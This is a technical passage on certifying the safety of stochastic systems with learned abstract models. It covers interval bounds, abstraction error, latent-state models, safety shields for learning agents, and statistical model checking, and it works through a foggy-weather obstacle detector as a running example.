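A joint guarantee nests the abstraction guarantee inside the statistical one, so for at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the data sets, the bound holds for every concrete state.

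### Adding the two errors

Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on how much two concrete states merged in $s$ can differ in their probability of moving to $s'$ under the same action. As before, $\bar p_n$ is the average of these probabilities with the weights that the data happened to have, and $c$ is the half-width of the confidence interval. For every concrete state $x$ in $s$,

$$|\hat p-p(x)|\ \le\ |\hat p-\bar p_n|+|\bar p_n-p(x)|\ \le\ c+\eta.$$

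The second term is at most $\eta$ because $\bar p_n$ is a weighted average of numbers that all lie within $\eta$ of $p(x)$. The analyst therefore widens the learned interval to

$$\big[\max(0,\ \hat p-c-\eta),\ \min(1,\ \hat p+c+\eta)\big].$$

This rule removes the main weakness of Starre and colleagues' martingale bound, which is that the analyst must know the weights behind the average. It also doesn't require independent samples.

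If all the widened intervals are correct at the same time, the learned model is a sound abstraction, and the induction from the section on merging states applies. Writing $s(x)$ for the abstract state of $x$, the result is

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big[\,V_N(x)\le W_N(s(x))\ \text{ for every } x\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

For the detector, $\eta$ is 0.48. With 10,000 frames the Hoeffding half-width is 0.0136, so the upper end of the widened interval is about 0.56, and the bound on the probability of five misses is $0.56^5\approx0.056$. This bound is valid, since even a foggy run collides with probability only 0.031. A hundred times as much data lowers the bound to 0.050, and no amount of data lowers it below 0.049.

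A better camera would help far more. If the detector missed only 5% of frames in fog, $\eta$ would be 0.03 and the pooled miss rate 0.023. The bound from 10,000 frames would be 1.3 in a million, compared with a collision probability of 0.3 in a million for a foggy run. The rule works well when the merged states are similar.

Dividing a continuous space into smaller tiles reduces $\eta$ but leaves fewer samples in each tile. Suppose the space has $d$ dimensions and the tiles have width $h$. If probabilities change smoothly with the concrete state, $\eta$ is proportional to $h$. If $N$ samples are spread evenly, each tile gets a number proportional to $Nh^d$, so $c$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{Nh^d}$. The sum of the two errors is smallest when $h$ is proportional to $N^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the total error then shrinks at the same rate. Halving it takes $2^{d+2}$ times as much data, or 16 times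 in two dimensions and 256 times in six.

### Why abstract data cannot supply η

As an earlier section showed, no one can tell the detector from one that misses 6.8% of frames in all weather by looking at frames from different runs. If the weather changes with every frame, recordings of whole runs don't help either, even though $\eta$ is 0.48 for the first detector and 0 for the second. The difference matters if someone drives the vehicle where fog is permanent or installs a controller that reacts to the weather.

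The same problem affects every random transition. An unrecorded variable could always determine the outcome before the step, in which case $\eta$ is 1. Abstract data are therefore compatible with $\eta=1$ whenever the recorded outcomes vary, and they can't justify a smaller upper limit.

Recordings of whole runs can justify a lower limit on $\eta$. With lasting fog, they show a miss probability of 0.068 in the first frame and 0.5 after four misses. Both numbers are averages of the miss probabilities in clear weather and in fog, so the probabilities in the two conditions must differ by at least 0.432. A test that finds memory in the data shows that $\eta$ is large, but failing to find memory does not show that $\eta$ is small.

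The upper limit has to come from outside the abstract data. The analyst may know the equations of motion or how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one concrete state to the next, or may be able to put the system into chosen concrete states and measure what happens. For the detector, someone with a fog machine could label 10,000 frames in fog. The Hoeffding interval for fog would have an upper end of about 0.515, and the bound on the probability of five misses would be 0.036. This is tighter than the 0.056 from widening the pooled interval, because the analyst no longer adds $\eta$ to an average that already includes some fog.

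### Sampling within cells

*Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the combined rule for systems whose equations of motion are known but whose random disturbances are not. The analyst has $N$ independent samples of the disturbance, such as wind gusts. A program builds intervals from reachable sets, as in the earlier construction for known disturbances, but uses fractions of the samples in place of the known probabilities. It then widens each interval by a Hoeffding margin at both ends.

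The width of the resulting interval includes both sampling error and abstraction error. Suppose that, of 10,000 sampled gusts, 2,900 carry the whole region into the target and 3,400 carry at least part of it there. With a confidence allowance of 5 in a million for this interval, the margin is 0.025, and the interval runs from 0.265 to 0.365. A million samples with the same proportions would narrow it to between 0.287 and 0.343. The gap of 0.05 between the two fractions is abstraction error, which only smaller regions can reduce.

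The analyst can also reuse the same disturbance samples for every region and every control input. Splitting a region doesn't leave less data for each part, so the analyst no longer has to trade tile size against sample size. The method assumes that the analyst knows the equations and can work out each disturbance from the recorded states and inputs. Gracia and colleagues also bound the probabilities of larger clusters of regions, which rules out some combinations of probabilities that separate intervals would allow. They report needing up to a thousand times fewer samples than earlier methods.

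Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, drop the assumption that the equations are known. Each of their data points consists of a state, a control input, and the state that followed. The analyst must also supply upper bounds on two Lipschitz constants, $L_X$ and $L_U$, which limit how far apart two next states can be under the same random disturbance. If the inputs are also equal, states a distance $r$ apart lead to next states at most $L_X r$ apart.

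If the system went from $x$ to $x^+$, then under the same disturbance it would have gone from any other state in the cell to a point in a ball around $x^+$. The radius of the ball is $L_X$ times the largest distance from $x$ to a point of the cell, plus $L_U$ times the difference between the recorded input and the input the controller will use. The program counts the balls that lie inside the target cell and the balls that touch it. It uses the first count for the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval and the second for the upper end.

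Nazeri and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car that has to reach a goal in a small maze. They used 200 million triples to build an abstract model with 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions, which took 72 minutes. They state a confidence of 95% for the model as a whole. With one cell per abstract state, the certified probabilities of success were vacuous. Dividing each cell into four or nine smaller cells, called voxels, and taking the lowest and highest ends over the voxels gave usable bounds.

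Undivided cells fail because the ball around $x^+$ is too wide to fit inside another cell. The car's next position is its current position plus a random displacement that doesn't depend on where it is, so $L_X$ is 1 and the ball is at least as wide as the cell it came from. The lower bound on the probability of every transition from one cell to another is therefore 0. With nine voxels, the balls are between a third and two thirds as wide as a cell along each axis, so some of them fit.

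The stated 95% guarantee is less secure than it looks. Nazeri and colleagues divide the error allowance by 10,000 because the model has fewer than 10,000 transitions. But each transition's interval combines nine voxel intervals, and the program also uses the data to pick the best of 121 control inputs for each voxel. A union bound over everything the program could have picked would cover about 23 million intervals. Using that bound would widen a Hoeffding interval by only about a quarter.

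The program also seems to leave out transitions that never appear in the samples, since the finished model has only about ten successors per action out of 145 possible ones. Each voxel and input has about 1,300 samples, so the upper end of the interval for a transition with a count of 0 is still about 0.01. The data don't justify leaving these transitions out without an assumption about the smallest transition probability, such as the $p_{\min}$ described earlier.

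The method also assumes that the recorded state is complete and that disturbances are independent from step to step. The Lipschitz constant accounts for differences between positions inside a cell, but not for a misaligned steering column, which would push the car the same way at every step of a run, just as fog raises the miss rate in every frame. An analyst may also lack a reliable constant. Nazeri and colleagues refer to methods for estimating it from data, but these need further assumptions about smoothness, because the steepest change in a data set is only a lower bound on the steepest change in the system.

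### Guarantees about most of a cell

An analyst without a smoothness constant can instead sample concrete states from a cell. Suppose a simulator gives the exact probability $p(x)$ of a dangerous move for each of $M$ randomly chosen states, and the analyst takes the largest value as the upper end of the interval. This is a simple case of the scenario approach, which researchers have used to abstract stochastic, non-deterministic and deterministic systems, according to Gracia and colleagues.

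In the standard guarantee, the states that exceed the sampled maximum make up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the cell only if all $M$ samples missed the worst share $\varepsilon$, which has probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^M$. With 3,000 samples and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this probability is just under 0.05, so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the interval covers at least 99.9% of the cell.

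The remaining 0.1% can contain any kind of state. In the group of 1,000 vehicles where one has a burst brake line, 1,000 random draws miss that vehicle with probability 0.37, and the sampled maximum is then 0. More draws make this less likely, but the guarantee never covers every concrete state, which the induction for sound abstractions requires.

The analyst can repair the induction by treating every uncovered state as unsafe. Suppose the uncovered states have a share $\varepsilon$ under the sampling distribution, and that at every step the real system is at most $\kappa$ times as likely as the sampling distribution to be in any given set of states. The probability that a run of $N$ steps meets an uncovered state is then at most $N\kappa\varepsilon$, and

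$$V_N(x)\ \le\ W_N(s)+N\kappa\varepsilon.$$

With 100 steps, $\kappa=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the added term is already 0.1. In practice $\kappa$ may be much larger, because real systems don't visit a cell evenly. A controller that steers along the edge of a cell, or a valve that always settles at the same setting, can keep the state mostly in a part of the cell that random sampling rarely reached. The inequality holds only if $\kappa$ also applies to the starting state, so it covers runs that start from a random state, not each $x$ separately.

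### Latent models with measured losses

In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) use a neural network to choose the abstract states. They record the behaviour of a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, then use the recordings to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each concrete state into a short string of bits and learns to reconstruct the state from it. The bit strings are the abstract states, called latent states. Training also produces transition probabilities between these states and a simplified policy that acts on latent states. The label of each concrete state is copied into its bits, so a safe state and an unsafe one never share a latent state. PRISM or Storm can then check the resulting model.

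Their measure of abstraction error is an average version of the one-step error from the section on approximate bisimulation:

$$L=\mathbb E_{x,a}\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|\hat P(s(x),a,s')-p(x,a,s')\big|\Big].$$

The average covers the concrete states and actions that occur when the simplified policy runs for a long time in the real environment. For the probability of reaching a target, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the real and latent values differ on average by at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. This bound assumes that the system has a single long-run distribution for each policy, which is true of tasks that restart after each run.

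Nobody can compute $L$ from a recording, because that would take many next states from the same concrete state. Delgrange and colleagues use a larger quantity that one recording does provide:

$$\dot L=\mathbb E\big[\,1-\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\big],$$

which is 1 minus the average probability that the latent model gave to the moves that actually happened.

For the detector's stream of frames without stopping, the true average loss is $0.9\times0.048+0.1\times0.432=0.086$, and the measurable loss is $2\times0.068\times0.932=0.127$. A detector that misses 6.8% of frames in all weather has a true loss of 0 but the same measurable loss, because the measurable loss uses only abstract data, which have the same distribution for single frames from both detectors. The value 0.127 is the true loss for a third kind of detector, in which a hidden variable fully determines every miss.

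The measurable loss is therefore safe but often far too large. With $\gamma=0.99$, it gives the detector a bound of 12.5 on a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. For a bound of 0.01, the latent model would have to give the moves that happen an average probability of 0.9999, so the method suits systems whose abstract moves are almost deterministic. Measuring the loss accurately enough to add only 0.01 to the bound at the same $\gamma$ takes about 220 million steps at 95% confidence. That figure assumes independent samples, but the steps come from one continuing interaction and may depend on each other.

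A small average loss can also hide a rare disaster. If the merged group contains 1,000 equally common vehicles and one burst brake line, and the model gives all of them a collision probability of 0.001, the average loss is 0.002. The loss for the vehicle with the burst line is 0.999. Delgrange and colleagues give a bound for individual states, but it weakens as a state becomes rarer. If $\xi(x)$ is the long-run share of time spent in $x$, two concrete states $x$ and $y$ with the same latent state differ in value by at most

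$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac1{\xi(x)}+\frac1{\xi(y)}\right).$$

With $L=10^{-6}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 0.2 if the system visits each of the two states once in 1,000 steps, and about 200 if it visits each once in a million steps.

The average form is useful when the safety claim is itself about an average. In the coupling argument from the previous section, the probability that the real run and the model diverge at each step equals the loss in the current concrete state. The error for a whole run is therefore at most the sum of the expected losses along it. For the detector this bound is 0.128, while the corresponding correction for the worst concrete state is 0.46. But the smaller figure depends on 10% of runs being foggy, so it does not bound the error for a vehicle sent out in fog.

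Training alone doesn't provide the guarantee, because Delgrange and colleagues optimise a related quantity that is easier to compute. The guarantee comes from measuring the loss afterwards. They also found that training can ignore the differences between states. On a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, their network ended up using only two latent states when they replayed the recorded steps evenly. They prevented this by more often replaying steps that fell into rarely used latent states. The final bound applies to the simplified policy, so a guarantee for the original network requires a separate argument.

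### Shields and the quotient they assume

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a learned interval model to restrict an agent while it learns. The restriction, called a shield, starts with a budget equal to the probability of a violation that the designer accepts. At each step the agent picks an action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if each next state's budget is at least that state's worst-case risk, and if the expected next budget doesn't exceed the current one under any probabilities in the intervals.

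For example, suppose a car with a risk budget of 0.02 considers a lane change. The change leads into a tight gap with probability at most 0.1, where the worst-case risk is 0.15, and otherwise to open road, where it is 0. The worst-case expected risk is $0.1\times0.15=0.015$, so the shield allows the manoeuvre. If there were less data and the upper end of the probability interval were 0.2, the worst-case expected risk would be 0.03, and the shield would block the manoeuvre. Because the expected budget never grows, the chance of a violation stays within the initial budget during training and afterwards.

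The theorem puts stricter conditions on the abstract states than running the shield does. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow two concrete states to share an abstract state only if they have the same label, the same available actions, and, for each action, the same set of possible distributions over the next abstract state. The resulting model is called the quotient. For an ordinary MDP, each set contains one distribution, and the condition is exact bisimulation. They then assume that the learned intervals contain the quotient's transition probabilities, which sampling ensures with the stated confidence.

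The detector's seven states fail this condition, because the probability of another miss is 0.02 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog. There is therefore no quotient over those states for the intervals to contain. A program would still compute intervals from the pooled counts and build a shield from them, without any warning that the theorem no longer applies.

Their more general theorem suggests a remedy, although they don't test it. The theorem covers concrete models in which every state has a set of possible distributions, and an adversary may choose a different one after every history. An analyst could assign the widened interval, with both $c$ and $\eta$, to every concrete state behind an abstract state. All the merged states would then have the same set, as the definition requires, and the adversary's choices could produce the real system. The shield would be valid but often very restrictive.

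In the experiments, the researchers sampled each state and action between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator. They compared four shields: one with the true probabilities, one with point estimates, one with intervals and a known list of possible transitions, and one with intervals and only a known $p_{\min}$. The interval shields kept to the safety level, but the point-estimate shield often did not. In a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required level. As the samples grew, the agents' rewards approached those under the true-probability shield.

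When the possible transitions are not known in advance, each state and action needs a minimum number of samples. If an action has one successor, $n$ identical observations give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of $(\tau/2)^{1/n}$, which exceeds $1-p_{\min}$ once $n$ exceeds about $\ln(2/\tau)/p_{\min}$. For $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\tau=5\times10^{-6}$, this requires about 1,300 samples for every state and action, even though the transition is deterministic.

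### Testing whole runs

Statistical model checking uses no abstract states. The analyst runs the complete system many times, counts the runs that fail, and computes a confidence interval for the probability of failure. The runs must be independent of one another, but behavior within a run can depend on its history in any way, so a hidden condition that lasts a whole run, such as fog, does not invalidate the interval.

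The detector's true collision probability is 0.0031. The chance of seeing at least one collision in 1,000 end-to-end runs is

$$1-(1-0.0031)^{1000}\approx0.96.$$

If the learned model's bound of 2.1 in a million were true, the chance of any collision in a thousand runs would be at most 0.002. A thousand runs would therefore almost certainly show that the certificate is false. Three collisions would be a typical result, and would give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.0077 on the collision probability, about two and a half times the true value.

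Certifying a very small probability takes many more runs. If the true probability were $\beta$, then $n$ runs would all end safely with probability $(1-\beta)^n$. When $\beta$ is one in a million, $n$ has to be about three million for this to fall to 0.05, which is the figure given earlier.

The analyst also has to fix the test plan in advance. If one collision occurs, certifying a collision rate of one in a million takes about 4.7 million runs in total. But an analyst who plans for three million runs and extends the test only after a collision gets a second chance to pass. A system whose true rate is exactly one in a million would pass this two-stage test with probability 0.076, which is more than the certificate's stated 5%.

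A valid result covers only the conditions under which the runs took place. It fixes three things:

- **The policy.** Three million runs with one controller say nothing about the next version, which needs its own three million.
- **The horizon.** A test of five-frame approaches doesn't bound the risk of ten approaches in a row, unless the analyst adds an argument about how they depend on each other.
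- **The distribution of conditions.** If half of next month's runs are foggy, last month's limit of 0.0077 is below the true value of 0.016.

An analyst who can record the weather can relax the last of these. Suppose that 1,000 runs in fog produce 31 collisions and 1,000 clear runs produce none. The upper limits on the collision probability, each with 97.5% confidence, are 0.044 in fog and 0.0037 in clear weather. For any share $w$ of foggy runs, the overall collision probability is then at most $0.044w+0.0037(1-w)$, with 95% confidence for all shares together. This bound is 0.0077 for 10% fog and 0.024 for 50%. The clear-weather limit is about a million times higher than the true value of 3.2 in a billion, because 1,000 runs are too few to show that an event is rarer than a few in 1,000.

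### Learned chains compared with whole-run tests

In *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) examined whether learning a Markov model is worth the trouble. They gave methods for learning Markov chains and statistical model checking the same computing time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and compared both sets of answers with the exact ones. The test systems included communication protocols from the PRISM benchmark collection and randomly generated chains.

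One of the learning methods, AALERGIA, builds its states from the data. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree of histories and merges two histories if they end in the same observation and are followed by similar futures. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs begin with the two histories, the estimated probabilities of each continuation have to differ by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{6\theta\ln n_1}{n_1}}+\sqrt{\frac{6\theta\ln n_2}{n_2}},$$

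where $\theta$ controls how readily the program merges.

In 10,000 runs of the detector, about 680 begin with one miss and 254 with two. The chance of a further miss is 0.373 after one and 0.493 after two. With $\theta=1$, the threshold for the difference is 0.60, so the program merges the two histories. It would need about 400,000 runs to tell them apart. The test merges histories when it detects no difference between them. This doesn't establish that the difference is small, so the test supplies no $\eta$.

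Wang and colleagues found that statistical model checking was significantly more accurate than the learned chains given the same time. Learning worked well when the true system had few states, as with random chains of eight states, and badly on some larger systems. In a leader-election protocol, the probability of finishing within a given number of rounds rises in jumps. Statistical model checking followed the jumps, but the learned chains gave a smooth curve that was far off for three, four and five rounds, probably because they had merged states from different rounds. Neither approach could handle very rare events. In one file-transfer protocol, the learned chains gave a probability of 0 for properties that were rare but possible.

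The comparison favours testing in one respect, since the runs were simulations that were easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues also studied systems that nobody can restart many times, including a working water-treatment testbed, where the chains had to be learned from one long recording. These chains gave the next reading of three sensors an average probability of more than 0.97 on data from a different day. However, the readings change slowly, so a model that always predicts no change might do nearly as well. The average is also weak evidence of how well the chains model rare sequences that end in an overflow.

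Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) address the choice of states directly in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*. They start with a single distinction, whether the unsafe condition holds, and learn a Markov chain over it. If the chain's risk exceeds the limit, they examine the paths responsible and use a statistical test to estimate whether the real system behaves that way. If it probably doesn't, they use a classifier to look for a new distinction that splits the misleading state, then repeat the process.

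This loop corrects a model only when it overstates the risk, because a model that understates it passes the first check and gets no closer look. The detector's seven-state model would pass any limit above 2.1 in a million, so the program would never look for a distinction such as the weather. Wang and colleagues note that the final chain must still be shown to be correct, since the property holds only if it is. They also assume that the logged variables capture enough of the system's behaviour.

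The chains in these studies had point estimates and no guarantee about merged states. The interval methods of the 2020s provide that guarantee, but testing is still useful because it can evaluate a fixed controller with far fewer samples. Estimating one controller's success probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 whole runs, which is under two million steps even at 100 steps each. The car model of Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million samples. Unlike a test, their method provides a controller chosen by the model checker and a bound for each starting cell with no limit on the number of steps.
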